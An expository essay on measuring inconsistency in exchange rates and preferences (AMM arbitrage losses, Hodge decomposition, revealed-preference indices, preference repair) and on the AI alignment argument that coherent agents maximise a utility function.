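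Whether fees cover the loss in practice depends on the program. In Uniswap version 2's pool of ether and USDC, a token tied to the dollar, Milionis and colleagues found that fees exceeded arbitrage losses by about 8% of the pool's value a year between August 2021 and July 2022. The people who supplied the reserves still lost money on average, because movements in ether's price accounted for almost all the variation in their returns. *Measuring Arbitrage Losses and Profitability of AMM Liquidity* (Fritsch and Canidio, 2024) found that fees were smaller than arbitrage losses in most of the largest Uniswap pools, but that version 2 pools did remarkably well.

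Sadeghi and colleagues, most of whom work at Uniswap's developer, found a similar pattern in trades from February to November 2025. They valued each trade at outside prices 15 seconds later and included fees. Five version 2 pools gained 9 to 21 basis points of the amount traded, although two of the estimates were too uncertain to rule out a loss. Of 21 pools in versions 3 and 4 that charged 0.05%, 19 lost money, usually less than 2 basis points. The largest loss, in a pool of ether and USDC, was $5.4 million.

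The newer versions let suppliers concentrate their reserves in a narrow range of prices. The same sum can then support more trading, but Milionis and colleagues show that the arbitrage loss per dollar of reserves grows without limit as the range narrows. Some suppliers also add reserves just before a trade and withdraw them right after it, collecting part of the fee with little exposure to later price changes. Sadeghi and colleagues estimate that in the pool with the largest loss, suppliers who left their reserves in place lost 1.5 basis points of the amount traded, compared with 1.15 for the pool as a whole.

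## Measuring how far rates are from a single value function

The designer of a trading program can choose a potential function and derive consistent rates from it, but someone studying an existing market or a person has to start with the observed rates or choices, which rarely fit a single value function exactly. Several methods measure the misfit, and some also replace the observed rates or preferences with consistent ones.

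### The closest price list

Suppose an apple trades for 2 eggs, a loaf for 3 apples, and a loaf for 6.6 eggs. A loaf buys 6.6 eggs, which buy 3.3 apples, which buy 1.1 loaves, so the loop gains 10%. The logarithms of the three rates around this loop sum to ln 1.1, or about 0.095. The sum would be zero if the rates came from a single price list.

To find the closest price list, we change the log rates until they sum to zero around the loop, keeping the sum of the squared changes as small as possible. Lowering one log rate by the full 0.095 gives a sum of squares of 0.0091. Lowering each of the three by a third of that, 0.032, gives the minimum, 0.0030. Every rate around the loop then falls by about 3.1%, and the new prices are 1 for an egg, 2.06 for an apple and 6.39 for a loaf. A loaf now trades for 6.39 eggs instead of 6.6, but for 3.10 apples instead of 3, because the loop trades apples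 for loaves and that rate fell.

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, apply this method to any table of pairwise comparisons. Let y(i→j) be the log rate between two goods, or the strength of someone's preference for i over j, so that y(j→i) = −y(i→j). The method finds one number s(i) for each good that minimises the sum, over all the compared pairs, of

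w(i,j) × [y(i→j) − (s(i) − s(j))]²

The weight w(i,j) can be the number of people who compared the pair. For exchange rates, s(i) is the logarithm of a price. If every pair of goods has a rate and all weights are equal, s(i) is the sum of y(i→j) over all other goods j, divided by the total number of goods.

The differences s(i) − s(j) are the part of the table that a value function can reproduce. The remainder is the circular part. At each good, the weighted remainders on its trades sum to zero, so the amount flowing in equals the amount flowing out. Otherwise, changing that good's number would improve the fit. In the example, the remainder is 0.032 on each of the three trades, all in the same direction around the loop.

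The circular part splits further into two components, which gives the three-part Hodge decomposition. One component is circulation around triangles, meaning three goods that all trade with each other. The other, the harmonic component, sums to zero around every triangle but not around some longer loop. It can exist only if some pairs of goods have no rate in the table. In the earlier ring of ten goods, where each traded only with its neighbours, any gain around the ring would be harmonic. The missing rates have the same effect as the forbidden region in the tea and biscuit example.

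This split can show which parts of a ranking to trust. In a hypothetical example from Jiang and colleagues, diners' preferences may be circular among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and also among caviar, foie gras and truffles, although almost everyone prefers the second group to the first. If the circular part comes mostly from triangles of closely ranked items, the ranking is still informative about items that are far apart. With n items, computing the potential takes around n³ steps, while separating the two circular components can take around n⁹.

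### How much of a table is circular?

A natural measure is the sum of squares of the circular part divided by the sum of squares of the whole table. Jiang and colleagues computed this share for six films, using Netflix ratings that the same customer had given in the same month. The share was 0.77 when they compared films by the average difference in stars, and 0.30 when they counted only which film each customer rated higher. A third table, based on ratios of scores, gave 1.15, but a share cannot exceed 1, so the figures may be unreliable.

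The method identified a doubtful part of the ranking, the order of *Witness* and *October Sky*. In two triangles that included these films, the average circulation per comparison was about four times the difference between their fitted scores. Their order also changed depending on how the researchers built the table.

The circular part of that table arose because different sets of viewers rated different pairs of films. If every viewer had rated all six films in the same month, the average differences would have fitted a potential exactly. A viewer who gives each film a number of stars has ranked them, so the 0.77 doesn't mean that any viewer had circular preferences.

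For exchange rates, the share is also flawed because it depends on the units. In the example with eggs, apples and loaves, the share is only 0.06%. If the eggs come in boxes of six and the apples in bags of three, a loaf buys 1.1 boxes, a box buys one bag and a bag buys one loaf. The share rises to 33%, although the loop still gains 10%. The circular part hasn't changed, but the logarithms of the prices are now much closer together. The gain around a loop is therefore a better measure of inconsistency between exchange rates.

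Jiang and colleagues also tried their method on seven currencies, using rates from Yahoo's online converter on 6 November 2007. The rates were already consistent up to rounding, so the method recovered a price list without needing to correct them.

*Graph-based Semi-Supervised & Active Learning for Edge Flows* found a small inconsistency in the midpoint rates for 25 currencies in October 2018. One Canadian dollar bought 0.6712 euros, a euro bought 130.852 yen, and a yen bought 0.0113876 Canadian dollars, so making all three trades would gain about 0.015% before spreads. The study's fair rates were below these midpoints by similar amounts, 0.0046%, 0.0053% and 0.0044%, so each adjustment removed roughly a third of the discrepancy. This was true although the study didn't use plain least squares and required each fair rate to lie between the buying and selling prices.

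### Choices made under a budget

A shopper's trade-off rates are harder to observe than a currency's exchange rate, but a shop's records show what the shopper bought and what else the same money would have bought. Suppose a shopper makes these purchases of tea, bread and coffee:

| | Prices of tea, bread, coffee | Quantities bought | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $2, $1, $4 | 1, 1, 2 | $11 | $8 |
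| Week 2 | $2, $3, $1 | 1, 2, 1 | $9 | $7 |

In week 1 the shopper could have bought the second basket for $3 less, but chose the first. In week 2 the shopper could have bought the first basket for $2 less, but chose the second. No fixed utility function under which more is better can explain both choices.

The example comes from Kader (2026), *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, and it violates the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. Let x(t) be the basket bought at prices p(t), and write p·x for the cost of basket x at prices p. The basket x(t) is directly revealed preferred to x(s) if x(s) cost no more than x(t) at prices p(t), that is, if p(t)·x(s) ≤ p(t)·x(t). A chain of such comparisons also reveals a preference for the first basket over the last. If x(t) is revealed preferred to x(s), directly or through a chain, the axiom requires that x(t) was not cheaper than x(s)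 when the shopper bought x(s).

Afriat's theorem says that a finite list of purchases satisfies the axiom if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains every purchase as the best affordable one. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, gives a third equivalent condition, which a computer can check. There must be a utility number u(t) and a positive multiplier λ(t) for each purchase such that, for every pair,

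u(s) − u(t) ≤ λ(t) × [p(t)·x(s) − p(t)·x(t)]

The multiplier converts money into utility at the time of purchase, much as an integrating factor does for smooth trade-off rates. Once the multipliers are fixed, each inequality limits the difference between two numbers without determining it, as in the condition for a price list to fit a market with spreads.

For the two weeks of shopping, the inequalities require u(2) − u(1) ≤ −3λ(1) and u(1) − u(2) ≤ −2λ(2). Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3λ(1) − 2λ(2), which is impossible with positive multipliers.

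Unlike the Frobenius condition, this test doesn't require smooth rates or knowledge of what the shopper would do at other prices. But its conclusion is weaker, because many different utility functions may explain the same purchases, and a later purchase may rule out all of them.

### Two measures of inconsistent choices

Afriat's cost-efficiency index measures how much waste we must allow before the contradictions disappear. For a given fraction e, we count a purchase as evidence of preference over another basket only if that basket cost at most e times what the shopper spent. The index is the upper limit of the values of e that leave no contradictions. In the example, the alternative cost 8/11 of the spending in week 1 and 7/9 in week 2. When e falls just below 7/9, the week 2 comparison no longer counts and the contradiction disappears, so the index is 7/9, or about 0.78.

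The money pump index measures how much an exploiter could gain, as a share of the shopper's spending. In week 1 the shopper gave up $3 to have the first basket instead of the second, and in week 2 gave up $2 to have the second instead of the first. Someone who charged for both exchanges could take $5 from the shopper, who spent $20 in total, so the index is 0.25. For a longer loop of choices, the index is the total savings forgone divided by the total spending in the loop.

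Each index misses some aspect of inconsistency. Suppose two goods cost $1 each, and a shopper spends $4 on 1 unit of the first and 3 of the second, when 3 of the first and 1 of the second would have cost the same. The first good then rises to $2, and the shopper switches to the other basket, paying $7 when the original basket would cost only $5. This violates the axiom, but the cost-efficiency index is still 1, its value for perfectly consistent choices, because any e below 1 discards the first comparison, in which the two baskets cost the same.

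The money pump index detects the violation and gives 2/11, or 18%. But if the second basket contained 3.01 units of the first good instead of 3, it would have cost slightly more than the first week's budget, so there would be no violation and the index would fall to zero. Andrews considers such jumps unappealing in a penalty for training AI models, and proposes using one minus the cost-efficiency index instead. If the prices are drawn at random from a continuous range and the model always spends its whole budget, exact ties almost never occur, so a cost-efficiency index of 1 then means that the choices satisfy the axiom.

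The cost-efficiency index depends only on the most serious violation. The money pump index applies to one loop at a time, so researchers usually report its mean or median over all the violations in a list of purchases. They can rarely count every violation, because 25 purchases allow about 1.18 trillion potential loops of exactly ten choices. Computing the exact mean is also NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large dataset.

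Kader estimates the mean by sampling random orderings of the purchases. Each ordering of n purchases generates (n − 1)² loops, or 576 for 25 purchases, and every other loop can be built by adding and subtracting these. Short loops appear in more orderings than long ones, so the method gives them less weight. The weighted average over all orderings equals the exact mean, and a sample of orderings approximates it.

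Kader applied the method to the grocery purchases of 494 households over 26 weeks. Of these, 396 violated the axiom, and their index averaged 6.07%. An older approximation that uses only loops of up to four choices had given 6.10%. The results are close because violations are concentrated in short loops, and all but one of the 396 households had a violation involving just two purchases. The new method is therefore more useful for longer records, where even counting the short loops takes a lot of computation. It could still need an impractical number of samples if a dataset's only violations were in very long loops.

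A household can also fail the test because its tastes changed. Someone who switches from coffee to tea in March may violate the axiom over the half-year even if their preferences were consistent on each day.

### Proposals to repair preferences

Some writers on AI alignment want to remove such inconsistencies as well as measure them. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* gives the example of an AI assistant that learns a gambling addict's preferences. The addict otherwise cares about money but has circular preferences that lead to predictable losses at the casino. An assistant that copied these preferences exactly would help the addict lose money, so it may need to use a corrected version of them.

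Michael Aird and Justin Shovelain proposed such a correction in 2020. They would split a field of preferences into a curl-free part and a remainder, discard the remainder, and derive a utility function from the curl-free part. They hoped this would make the preferences consistent while changing them as little as possible, but they hadn't yet implemented it.

In the discrete version, if Alice's four preferences are equally strong and she has compared no other pairs, her whole table is circular. The closest potential gives all four cars the same number, so the repair leaves her indifferent between cars she had clear preferences about.

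In 2022, Kirchner instead trained a neural network to predict which of two items a person would choose. The network assigns each item a utility, and the larger the difference between two utilities, the more confident its prediction. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* reports that the network could still recover the correct order when 10% of the choices were random. When Kirchner made the preferences among neighbouring items circular, the network gave those items similar utilities. Least squares also gives items in a loop similar utilities, so both methods treat circular preferences as near-indifference. For a short list of items, a table with one adjustable number per item would work as well. A neural network is more useful when it must also estimate utilities for items that nobody has compared.

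### Why least squares?

Least squares is the natural choice if every observed rate equals a true rate plus a small random error, with errors of similar size throughout the table. If most rates are exact and a few are badly wrong, minimising the sum of the absolute errors works better because it gives large errors less influence. Jiang and colleagues discuss this alternative, which requires linear programming but is practical.

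The two methods give different answers in the earlier market where the egg seller pays 13.2 eggs for a cheese:

| Trade | Posted rate | Least squares | Least absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese for eggs | 13.2 | 12.59 | 12 |
| Cheese for apples | 6 | 6.14 | 6 |
| Cheese for loaves | 2 | 2.05 | 2 |
| Loaf for eggs | 6 | 6.14 | 6 |
| Loaf for apples | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Apple for eggs | 2 | 2.05 | 2 |

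Least squares changes five of the six rates, while minimizing the absolute errors changes only the egg seller's offer. Which method is better depends on how the inconsistency arose. With only three goods, minimizing the absolute errors can't show which rate is wrong, because every way of dividing the correction around the loop gives the same total error.

A third kind of repair ignores the strength of preferences and reverses as few of them as possible. For votes, this is Kemeny's rule. Least squares on a complete table of equally weighted yes-or-no comparisons instead gives the same order as the Borda count, which awards an option a point for every rival it beats on each ballot. According to a theorem that Jiang and colleagues cite, the two rules can produce very different orders. The only guarantee is that each rule ranks the other's first choice above the other's last choice.

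Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee with a strength of 1, tea to water with a strength of 1, and coffee to water with a strength of 10. Least squares gives tea 0.67, coffee 3 and water −3.67, which puts coffee ahead of tea. But the original preferences had no loop, and Kemeny's rule would not change them. Curl has the same problem, because it can be nonzero even when the trade-off rates already come from a utility function.

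Whether the reversal is a mistake depends on what the strengths mean. If they are dollar amounts, the person would accept just over $1 to trade tea for water, pay almost $10 to trade the water for coffee, and pay almost $1 more to trade the coffee for the original tea. This loop loses nearly $10, so at least one of the amounts must change. If the strengths are only answers on a questionnaire, the repair has reversed a sensible ranking because the strengths aren't additive.

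*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* compares the two repairs more systematically. It represents preferences as arrows between options and looks for the complete ranking that requires the fewest added or deleted arrows. This is equivalent to deleting the smallest set of arrows that breaks every loop and then filling in the missing comparisons. The problem is NP-hard and often has several solutions. Across all possible sets of arrows, the average number of equally good rankings is 2.6 for three options and 9.4 for five. Least squares is much faster and gives a single answer, if ties are acceptable.

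Neither method always preserves the parts of a person's preferences that were already consistent. For example, someone may rank fruits consistently and dairy products consistently but have circular preferences when comparing the two groups. Repairing those cycles can change the ranking of fruits. Across all cases with five options, the fewest-edits method preserved such consistent subsets about 97% of the time on average, and least squares about 93%.

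No efficient method can preserve every consistent subset of the preferences. If there are k separate loops of three options each, and every option in one loop is preferred to every option in the next, a consistent subset can include one preference from each loop, which gives 3^k combinations. A single ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in each loop, so it covers at most 2^k of these combinations. Covering them all takes at least 1.5^k rankings, or 58 for ten loops.

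If a person prefers everything in one group to everything outside it, the fewest-edits method provably keeps that group on top. The post conjectures that least squares does too when all arrows have equal weight, and reports no counterexample among all cases with up to five options and random samples with up to 13. Least squares can fail to do so when strengths are unequal. In the drinks example, the person preferred tea to both alternatives, but coffee came first.

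Preferences about risk are harder to repair. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Expected utility theory forbids this combination, because the second pair differs from the first only by replacing an 89% chance of $1 million with an 89% chance of nothing. Strengths of preference between the three sums of money can't represent this combination either. The post considers a richer representation that allows any relation between gambles, but finds no method for repairing such a relation.

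### Is the circular part an error?

Jiang and colleagues argue that circularity is not always noise. A majority can prefer a to b, b to c and c to a even if every voter has a consistent ranking, and a person who judges options by several criteria can have the same cycle of preferences. When the circular part is large, Jiang and colleagues see no reason to regard the fitted ranking as more informative than that part.

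Some readers of Aird and Shovelain's proposal went further and argued that a person may value moving between states for its own sake. Someone who longs for the city while in the country, and for the country while in the city, may enjoy alternating between them. Removing the curl would erase this preference. One reply is to rank whole histories instead of momentary states. A year divided between city and country can then rank above a year spent entirely in either, without making the ranking circular. But people can't compare complete histories of their lives, let alone of the world, so any practical method must use short descriptions that leave much out.

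One critic suggested that a powerful AI system serving many people should tolerate circular majorities and often leave the status quo alone, instead of maximising one function. A defender of consistency replied that a consistent ranking could put any outcome such a system could reach at the top. The critic accepted this for a correct ranking but pointed out that pursuing a slightly wrong one with great power might lead somewhere terrible, whereas a system that left more decisions to others would do less damage. The defender then asked whether a consistent ranking could include the value of leaving decisions to others. It could, but whoever specified the ranking would also have to specify that value correctly.

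How the questions are asked can also create the circular part. Alice's answers can form a loop if she compares the cars two at a time, but not if she has to rank all four at once. Each pair may also draw her attention to a different feature, such as price for one pair and comfort for the next. If she will eventually choose from all four, ranking them together is closer to the real decision. This doesn't work for long lists, because most people can rank only five to nine options at a time, according to a claim cited by Jiang and colleagues. Pairwise questions are easier to answer, but some of the loops they reveal may disappear if people see their conflicting answers side by side and can revise them.

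## The AI alignment argument from consistent trade-off rates

A well-known argument in AI alignment holds that a competent agent's preferences will not need repair, because an agent that gets as much as it can of the things it wants must trade them off at consistent rates. The argument concludes that we can describe such an agent as maximising a utility function. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), an early writer on the risks of AI, gives a widely cited version in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. As Grace (2021) describes in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, people infer that advanced AI systems will tend to be goal-directed, consistently doing whatever makes certain outcomes more likely.

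### The price of a life

In a 2000 experiment, psychologists told people about Robert, a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Most subjects were angry that Robert even considered the question. Yudkowsky points out that the other needs presumably include saving lives.

Suppose Robert has $100 million, cares equally about every life and doesn't care about money. He can train nurses in hygiene for $10,000, which saves an expected 100 lives. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves 3 lives, and a transplant costs $1 million and saves 1. If he paid for the transplant but refused the machine, he could cancel the transplant, buy the machine, save two more lives and have $900,000 left. To save as many lives as possible, he must accept the options below some cost per life and reject those above it. Options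 that can't be bought in part are an exception, since Robert can't afford a $200 million project even if it would save 100,000 lives at $2,000 each.

An observer can infer this price from Robert's choices, but Robert may never think of it. He may just adjust the budget until he can't find a way to save more people. If he accepts every option below $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000, and has none in between, then prices of $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well.

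Robert might also value some lives more than others, for example by counting a ten-year-old as equal to five 70-year-olds. The number of lives he saves then no longer shows whether he is wasting money. Yudkowsky switches to fruit to explain this case:

| Alice's trade | Apples afterwards | Oranges afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 8 | 1 |
| Gives 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
| Gives 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 |
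| Gives 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 |

Alice ends up with three fewer apples and nothing in return. If an orange has a fixed value in apples, her first trade makes sense only if that value is at least four, and her second only if it is at most two.

The argument generalises from Alice in five steps:

1. The agent wants more of each good, other things being equal.
2. If no fixed set of relative values fits its trades, other trades would have given it more of some good and no less of any other.
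3. A competent agent does not waste goods in this way.
4. Its trades therefore fit a fixed set of relative values, such as 1 for an apple, 2 for an orange and 0.5 for a plum.
5. These numbers can serve as amounts of a common unit, which Yudkowsky calls the utilon. The function that assigns them is a utility function.

Yudkowsky qualifies the third step. Perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, even for a powerful AI. But if the AI is much more capable than people, they won't notice its remaining mistakes either, so it will look to them as if it has a utility function.

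Yudkowsky describes these demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not proofs. *There are no coherence theorems* replies that no such theorem exists, an objection that relies on agents with incomplete preferences. Even for an agent that can rank every option, the second step needs care because Robert's case and Alice's rest on different results.

### Choosing from a menu

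Robert has all his options available at once and can compare them before spending anything. To see why this leads to a single price, suppose he divides $100 million between two wards. With x million dollars, the first ward saves 80√x lives and the second saves 60√x, so each additional million saves fewer lives than the one before.

If Robert splits the money evenly, the wards save about 990 people. Another million would then save about 5.7 lives in the first ward and 4.2 in the second, so he should move money to the first until the two rates are equal. This happens at $64 million for the first ward and $36 million for the second. The wards then save 1,000 people, and another million would save about 5 lives in either one, so Robert's price is $200,000 per life.

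The common rate of 5 lives per million dollars is a Lagrange multiplier. In general, suppose someone wants to maximise f(x₁, …, xₙ) while using exactly b units of a resource, and that the activities x₁, …, xₙ together use g(x₁, …, xₙ) units. At a smooth maximum where every activity can be adjusted up or down, there is a number λ such that

∂f/∂xᵢ = λ × ∂g/∂xᵢ for every activity i.

Ellerman interprets this condition as the absence of arbitrage. A small increase in an activity uses some of the resource and produces some of what the person wants, so each activity resembles a bank that exchanges one for the other. If two banks offered different rates, moving resources from the worse bank to the better one would produce a sure gain. The maximum therefore requires all the banks to offer the same rate, λ. If Robert also had a limited number of nursing hours, they would have their own multiplier,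 so dollars and hours would each have an exchange rate with lives.

A similar result holds when Robert cares separately about children and old people. Suppose that in one part of the budget he gives up eight old people to save two children, and in another he gives up two children to save four old people. Undoing both decisions would save four more old people without losing any children. If returns diminish in every ward and no such rearrangement is possible, his budget is the best one for some relative value of the two groups.

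However, equal rates don't guarantee a good choice. Hosoya's agent, which values a good more as it gets more of it, has equal rates at the worst bundle it can afford. The menu argument shows only that someone who has made the best choice must have a common rate.

### Trades that arrive one at a time

Alice receives offers one after another, and her holdings change between them. The loop theorem gives a price list for such trades if the trader's rates are fixed, but an agent's rates usually depend on what it has.

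Consider an agent with 12 apples and 1 orange whose utility is the number of apples times the number of oranges. Someone offers it an orange for 4 apples. Accepting would leave it with 8 apples and 2 oranges and raise its utility from 12 to 16, so it accepts. Someone else then offers an orange for 3 apples. Accepting would leave it with 5 apples and 3 oranges and lower its utility to 15, so it refuses.

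The agent traded 4 apples for an orange and then refused to trade 3 apples for another. A single utility function explains both decisions, although no fixed exchange rate does. At first the agent would have traded up to 6 apples for one more orange, but after the first trade it would trade only about 2.7. Every trade it accepts raises the same utility function, so no loop of trades can exploit it.

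If both offers had been open at once, the agent should have taken the one that required fewer apples, which would have left it with 9 apples and 2 oranges. Yudkowsky's second step is therefore literally true here, because different trades would have given the agent one more apple and the same number of oranges. But the agent could have made those trades only if it had known that the better offer was coming. A series of decisions can be wasteful in hindsight even if each one was sensible at the time.

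Robert's price per life isn't fixed either. If his budget rose to $400 million the next year, the best division would save 2,000 people, and his price would be $400,000 per life. An observer who combined the two years would see him refuse to pay $300,000 for a life and later pay it. This is wasteful only if he could have moved money between the years. If he could have spent $250 million each year, he would have saved about 3,162 people instead of 3,000.

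The fourth step of the argument is therefore too strong. Avoiding losses over time may require a utility function, under the conditions described in earlier sections, but it doesn't require goods to have fixed relative values. A common unit can still measure the agent's utility, but the number of utilons each apple adds depends on what else the agent owns.

### From sure goods to bets

Whether the agent with 12 apples should have waited for a cheaper offer depends on how likely one was. Trades in fruit can't show how likely it had to be, even if they reveal the agent's whole ranking of holdings. Suppose that waiting gives a utility of 18 if the cheaper offer comes and 12 if it doesn't, while buying now gives 16. An agent that maximises its expected utility should wait if the chance of the offer is above 67%. But squaring the utility function leaves every trade in fruit unchanged, and an agent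 that maximises the expected value of the square should wait if the chance is above 62%.

Treating bets as goods isn't enough to fix this. Suppose one ticket pays an apple if a coin lands heads and another pays an apple if it lands tails. An agent will buy or sell the heads ticket for 0.6 apples and the tails ticket for 0.7. These rates come from a price list, with 1 for an apple, so no loop of swaps gains anything. But a dealer can sell the agent both tickets for 1.3 apples and later pay it exactly one apple, however the coin lands. The dealer profits because the two tickets together are only as good as one apple, and the exchange rates don't include that fact.

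Yudkowsky uses the same two numbers to argue that probabilities must add up to one. An agent that gave heads a weight of 0.6 and tails 0.7 would swap an apple for a promise of 0.8 apples whichever way the coin lands, because it would value that promise at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. The argument assumes that the agent multiplies values by weights and adds the results. For that step, Yudkowsky refers to a theorem by the statistician Abraham Wald, without attempting a simple demonstration of it. *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing*, a post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, identifies the same gap and proposes filling it with a theorem from finance.

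Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, prove a theorem of this kind, which goes back to the statistician Bruno de Finetti in 1937. They describe a gamble by its payoff in each possible state of the world. They assume that an agent who accepts a small gamble will also accept a scaled-down version of it, and that an agent who accepts each of two gambles will accept both together. Under these assumptions, some probability distribution over the states gives every acceptable gamble an expected value of at least zero if and only if no combination of acceptable gambles loses money in every state.

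In the proof, each gamble is a point whose coordinates are its payoffs in the different states. Because the agent accepts sums and scaled versions of acceptable gambles, these gambles form a cone with its tip at zero. If the cone contains no point with a loss in every state, a plane through zero separates it from all such points. The plane's coefficients are never negative, so dividing them by their total turns them into probabilities.

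These probabilities need not be the agent's beliefs. Nau and McCardle interpret the number for each state as

(the agent's probability of the state) × (the value to the agent of an extra dollar in that state),

rescaled so that the numbers sum to one. They call the results risk-neutral probabilities, because someone who cared only about average winnings and held these beliefs would accept the same small gambles.

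They illustrate the difference with a share that costs $20 and will be worth $36 next year if conditions are good and $12 if they are bad. The interest rate is 8%, so $20 today is equivalent to $21.60 next year. The price implies a 40% chance of good conditions, because 0.4 × 36 + 0.6 × 12 = 21.60. An investor who thinks good and bad conditions are equally likely may still accept this price if a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to them in bad conditions. Another investor may value dollars equally in both cases and believe that the chance of good conditions is 40%. Both would make the same small bets, so the bets can't show which investor has which beliefs.

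Nau and McCardle don't regard this as a defect. In their view, the combined quantity guides trade and is observable in markets even when beliefs and utilities remain hidden. *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions* (Nau, 2025) still treats the absence of arbitrage as the most elementary axiom of rationality. But the alignment argument is usually meant to establish a stronger conclusion, that the agent has beliefs and goals that we can describe separately.

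The theorem also applies only to small gambles. Winning a large bet changes what the next dollar is worth to the agent, so an agent that would accept either of two large gambles may reasonably refuse to take both together. Like trade-off rates between sure goods, the resulting prices apply only at the agent's present holdings.

### What expected utility adds

Yudkowsky defends the stronger conclusion with another series of trades. Suppose an agent prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. A coin toss will decide whether the agent gets nothing or the option selected by a switch, which is currently set to the certain million. Before the toss, the agent pays a penny to move the switch to the gamble, because its overall choice is between a 45% chance of $5 million and a 50% chance of $1 million. If it wins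 the toss, it pays another penny to move the switch back, so it has spent two cents to restore the original setting. The example takes the probabilities as given, and the agent, like the stamp collector, fails to foresee that it will reverse its decision.

Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, ask instead what an investor's purchases must look like if they come from fixed beliefs and a single utility function for money. Suppose a rain ticket pays $3 if it rains on a certain date, a dry ticket pays $3 if it doesn't, and an investor makes these purchases in two separate rounds:

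| | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Rain tickets bought | Dry tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | $2 | $1 | 3 | 2 |
| Round 2 | $1 | $2 | 4 | 6 |

In round 1 the investor buys more rain tickets than dry tickets, although rain tickets cost twice as much. If each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, this makes sense only if the investor believes rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. In round 2 the investor buys more dry tickets, although they now cost twice as much as rain tickets. This makes sense only if the investor believes dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain, so no fixed beliefs fit both rounds.

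The investor still passes the weaker tests. One ticket of each kind together cost $3 and pay exactly $3, so no one can make a sure gain at these prices. The purchases also satisfy the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, because the investor spent $8 in round 1, when the tickets bought later would have cost $14. Some utility function therefore explains the choices, and it can be a sum of separate utilities for money in rain and money in dry weather. Expected utility also requires a given sum of money to have the same value in both kinds of weather.

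Echenique and Saito turn this reasoning into a general condition. For each purchase and each state, the best choice satisfies

μ × u′(x) = λ × p,

where μ is the investor's probability for the state, x is the money the investor would receive in it, p is the price of a dollar in that state and λ is the purchase's Lagrange multiplier. An observer sees only x and p. To eliminate the rest, Echenique and Saito compare amounts in pairs, with the larger amount first. They choose the pairs so that each state comes first as often as it comes second, and so does each purchase. When we multiply the equations' ratios together, all the beliefs and multipliers cancel. The larger amount never has the higher marginal utility, so the product of the price ratios can be at most one.

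In the example, the pairs are rain over dry in round 1 and dry over rain in round 2, and the product is 2/1 × 2/1 = 4. Echenique and Saito prove that purchases fit expected utility with diminishing marginal utility exactly when no such product exceeds one, so the purchases in the example don't fit. If each pair may compare only amounts in the same state, the condition is weaker and allows the value of money to depend on the state.

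The condition resembles the one-way loop condition, because it also requires a product of ratios to be at most one, but its comparisons come from quantities bought rather than a sequence of swaps. Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, shows that theories of risk and of saving over time lead to similar rules. Each requires larger purchases to go with lower prices, after adjusting the prices in a way that depends on the theory. When the probabilities are known, for instance, one divides each price by the probability of its state. An argument that a competent AI must maximise expected utility has to explain why the AI's choices would satisfy this extra condition, and avoiding losses around loops of sure goods doesn't explain it.

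### Does any behaviour maximise some utility function?

A common objection is that having a utility function is trivial, because any agent maximises the function that assigns 1 to the exact history in which it does what it actually does and 0 to every other history. *What do coherence arguments actually prove* credits the alignment researcher Rohin Shah with the point that agents with preferences over whole histories can behave in any way. Alice, for example, might have wanted to make exactly those three trades.

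Wentworth replies that the claim has content once we specify what the utility function is about. In an earlier version of this reply, resources such as money or energy measure the agent's preferences. The stamp collector who pays to get her own stamp back may have a utility function over histories of swaps, but she can't have one over stamps and money in which more money is always better. This version assumes that the agent wants more of the resource, and it requires someone to decide what counts as a resource.

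*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a later post by Wentworth, leaves out resources and attaches value only to the state of the world at some final time. At each step before then, the current state and the agent's action determine the next state. Suppose that every state is reachable from every other in one step, and that the agent always stays where it is. For any two states A and B, an agent that starts in A could have moved to B, so if its behaviour is optimal, A must be worth at least as much as B. The same reasoning starting from B shows that B must be worth at least as much as A. The behaviour is therefore optimal only if all final states are equally good.

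The general proof works the same way. If an agent sometimes ends in A when it could have reached B, and at other times ends in B when it could have reached A, any values that make its behaviour optimal must rate the two equally. If chains of these equalities connect all the final states, the agent's behaviour is optimal only if all their values are equal. Otherwise, the states fall into groups, which we can rank by the agent's choices between them. That ranking gives values, not all equal, for which its behaviour is optimal.

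The theorem applies even if no one tries to exploit the agent. When people object that nobody will ever try to pump them for money, Wentworth replies that the world presents everyone with choices anyway. The restriction to final states is essential, because if the agent can also receive rewards along the way, we can choose rewards for each step that make any behaviour optimal. Wentworth concludes that consistency constrains agents that plan for distant outcomes but hardly constrains agents that care about what happens immediately.

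*Coherence of Caches and Agents*, also by Wentworth, applies the idea to an agent that stores an estimate of how good each state is. If the agent cares only about the final state, the value of a state must equal the highest value among the states it can reach in the next step. We can check this one step at a time, without knowing what the agent ultimately wants. A failure shows that the estimates don't come from any utility function over final states, much as a failed loop shows that exchange rates don't come from any price list. Learned estimates could easily fail this check. Wentworth's example is a person who picks up the idea that spreading some message is very important, although it serves none of their other goals.

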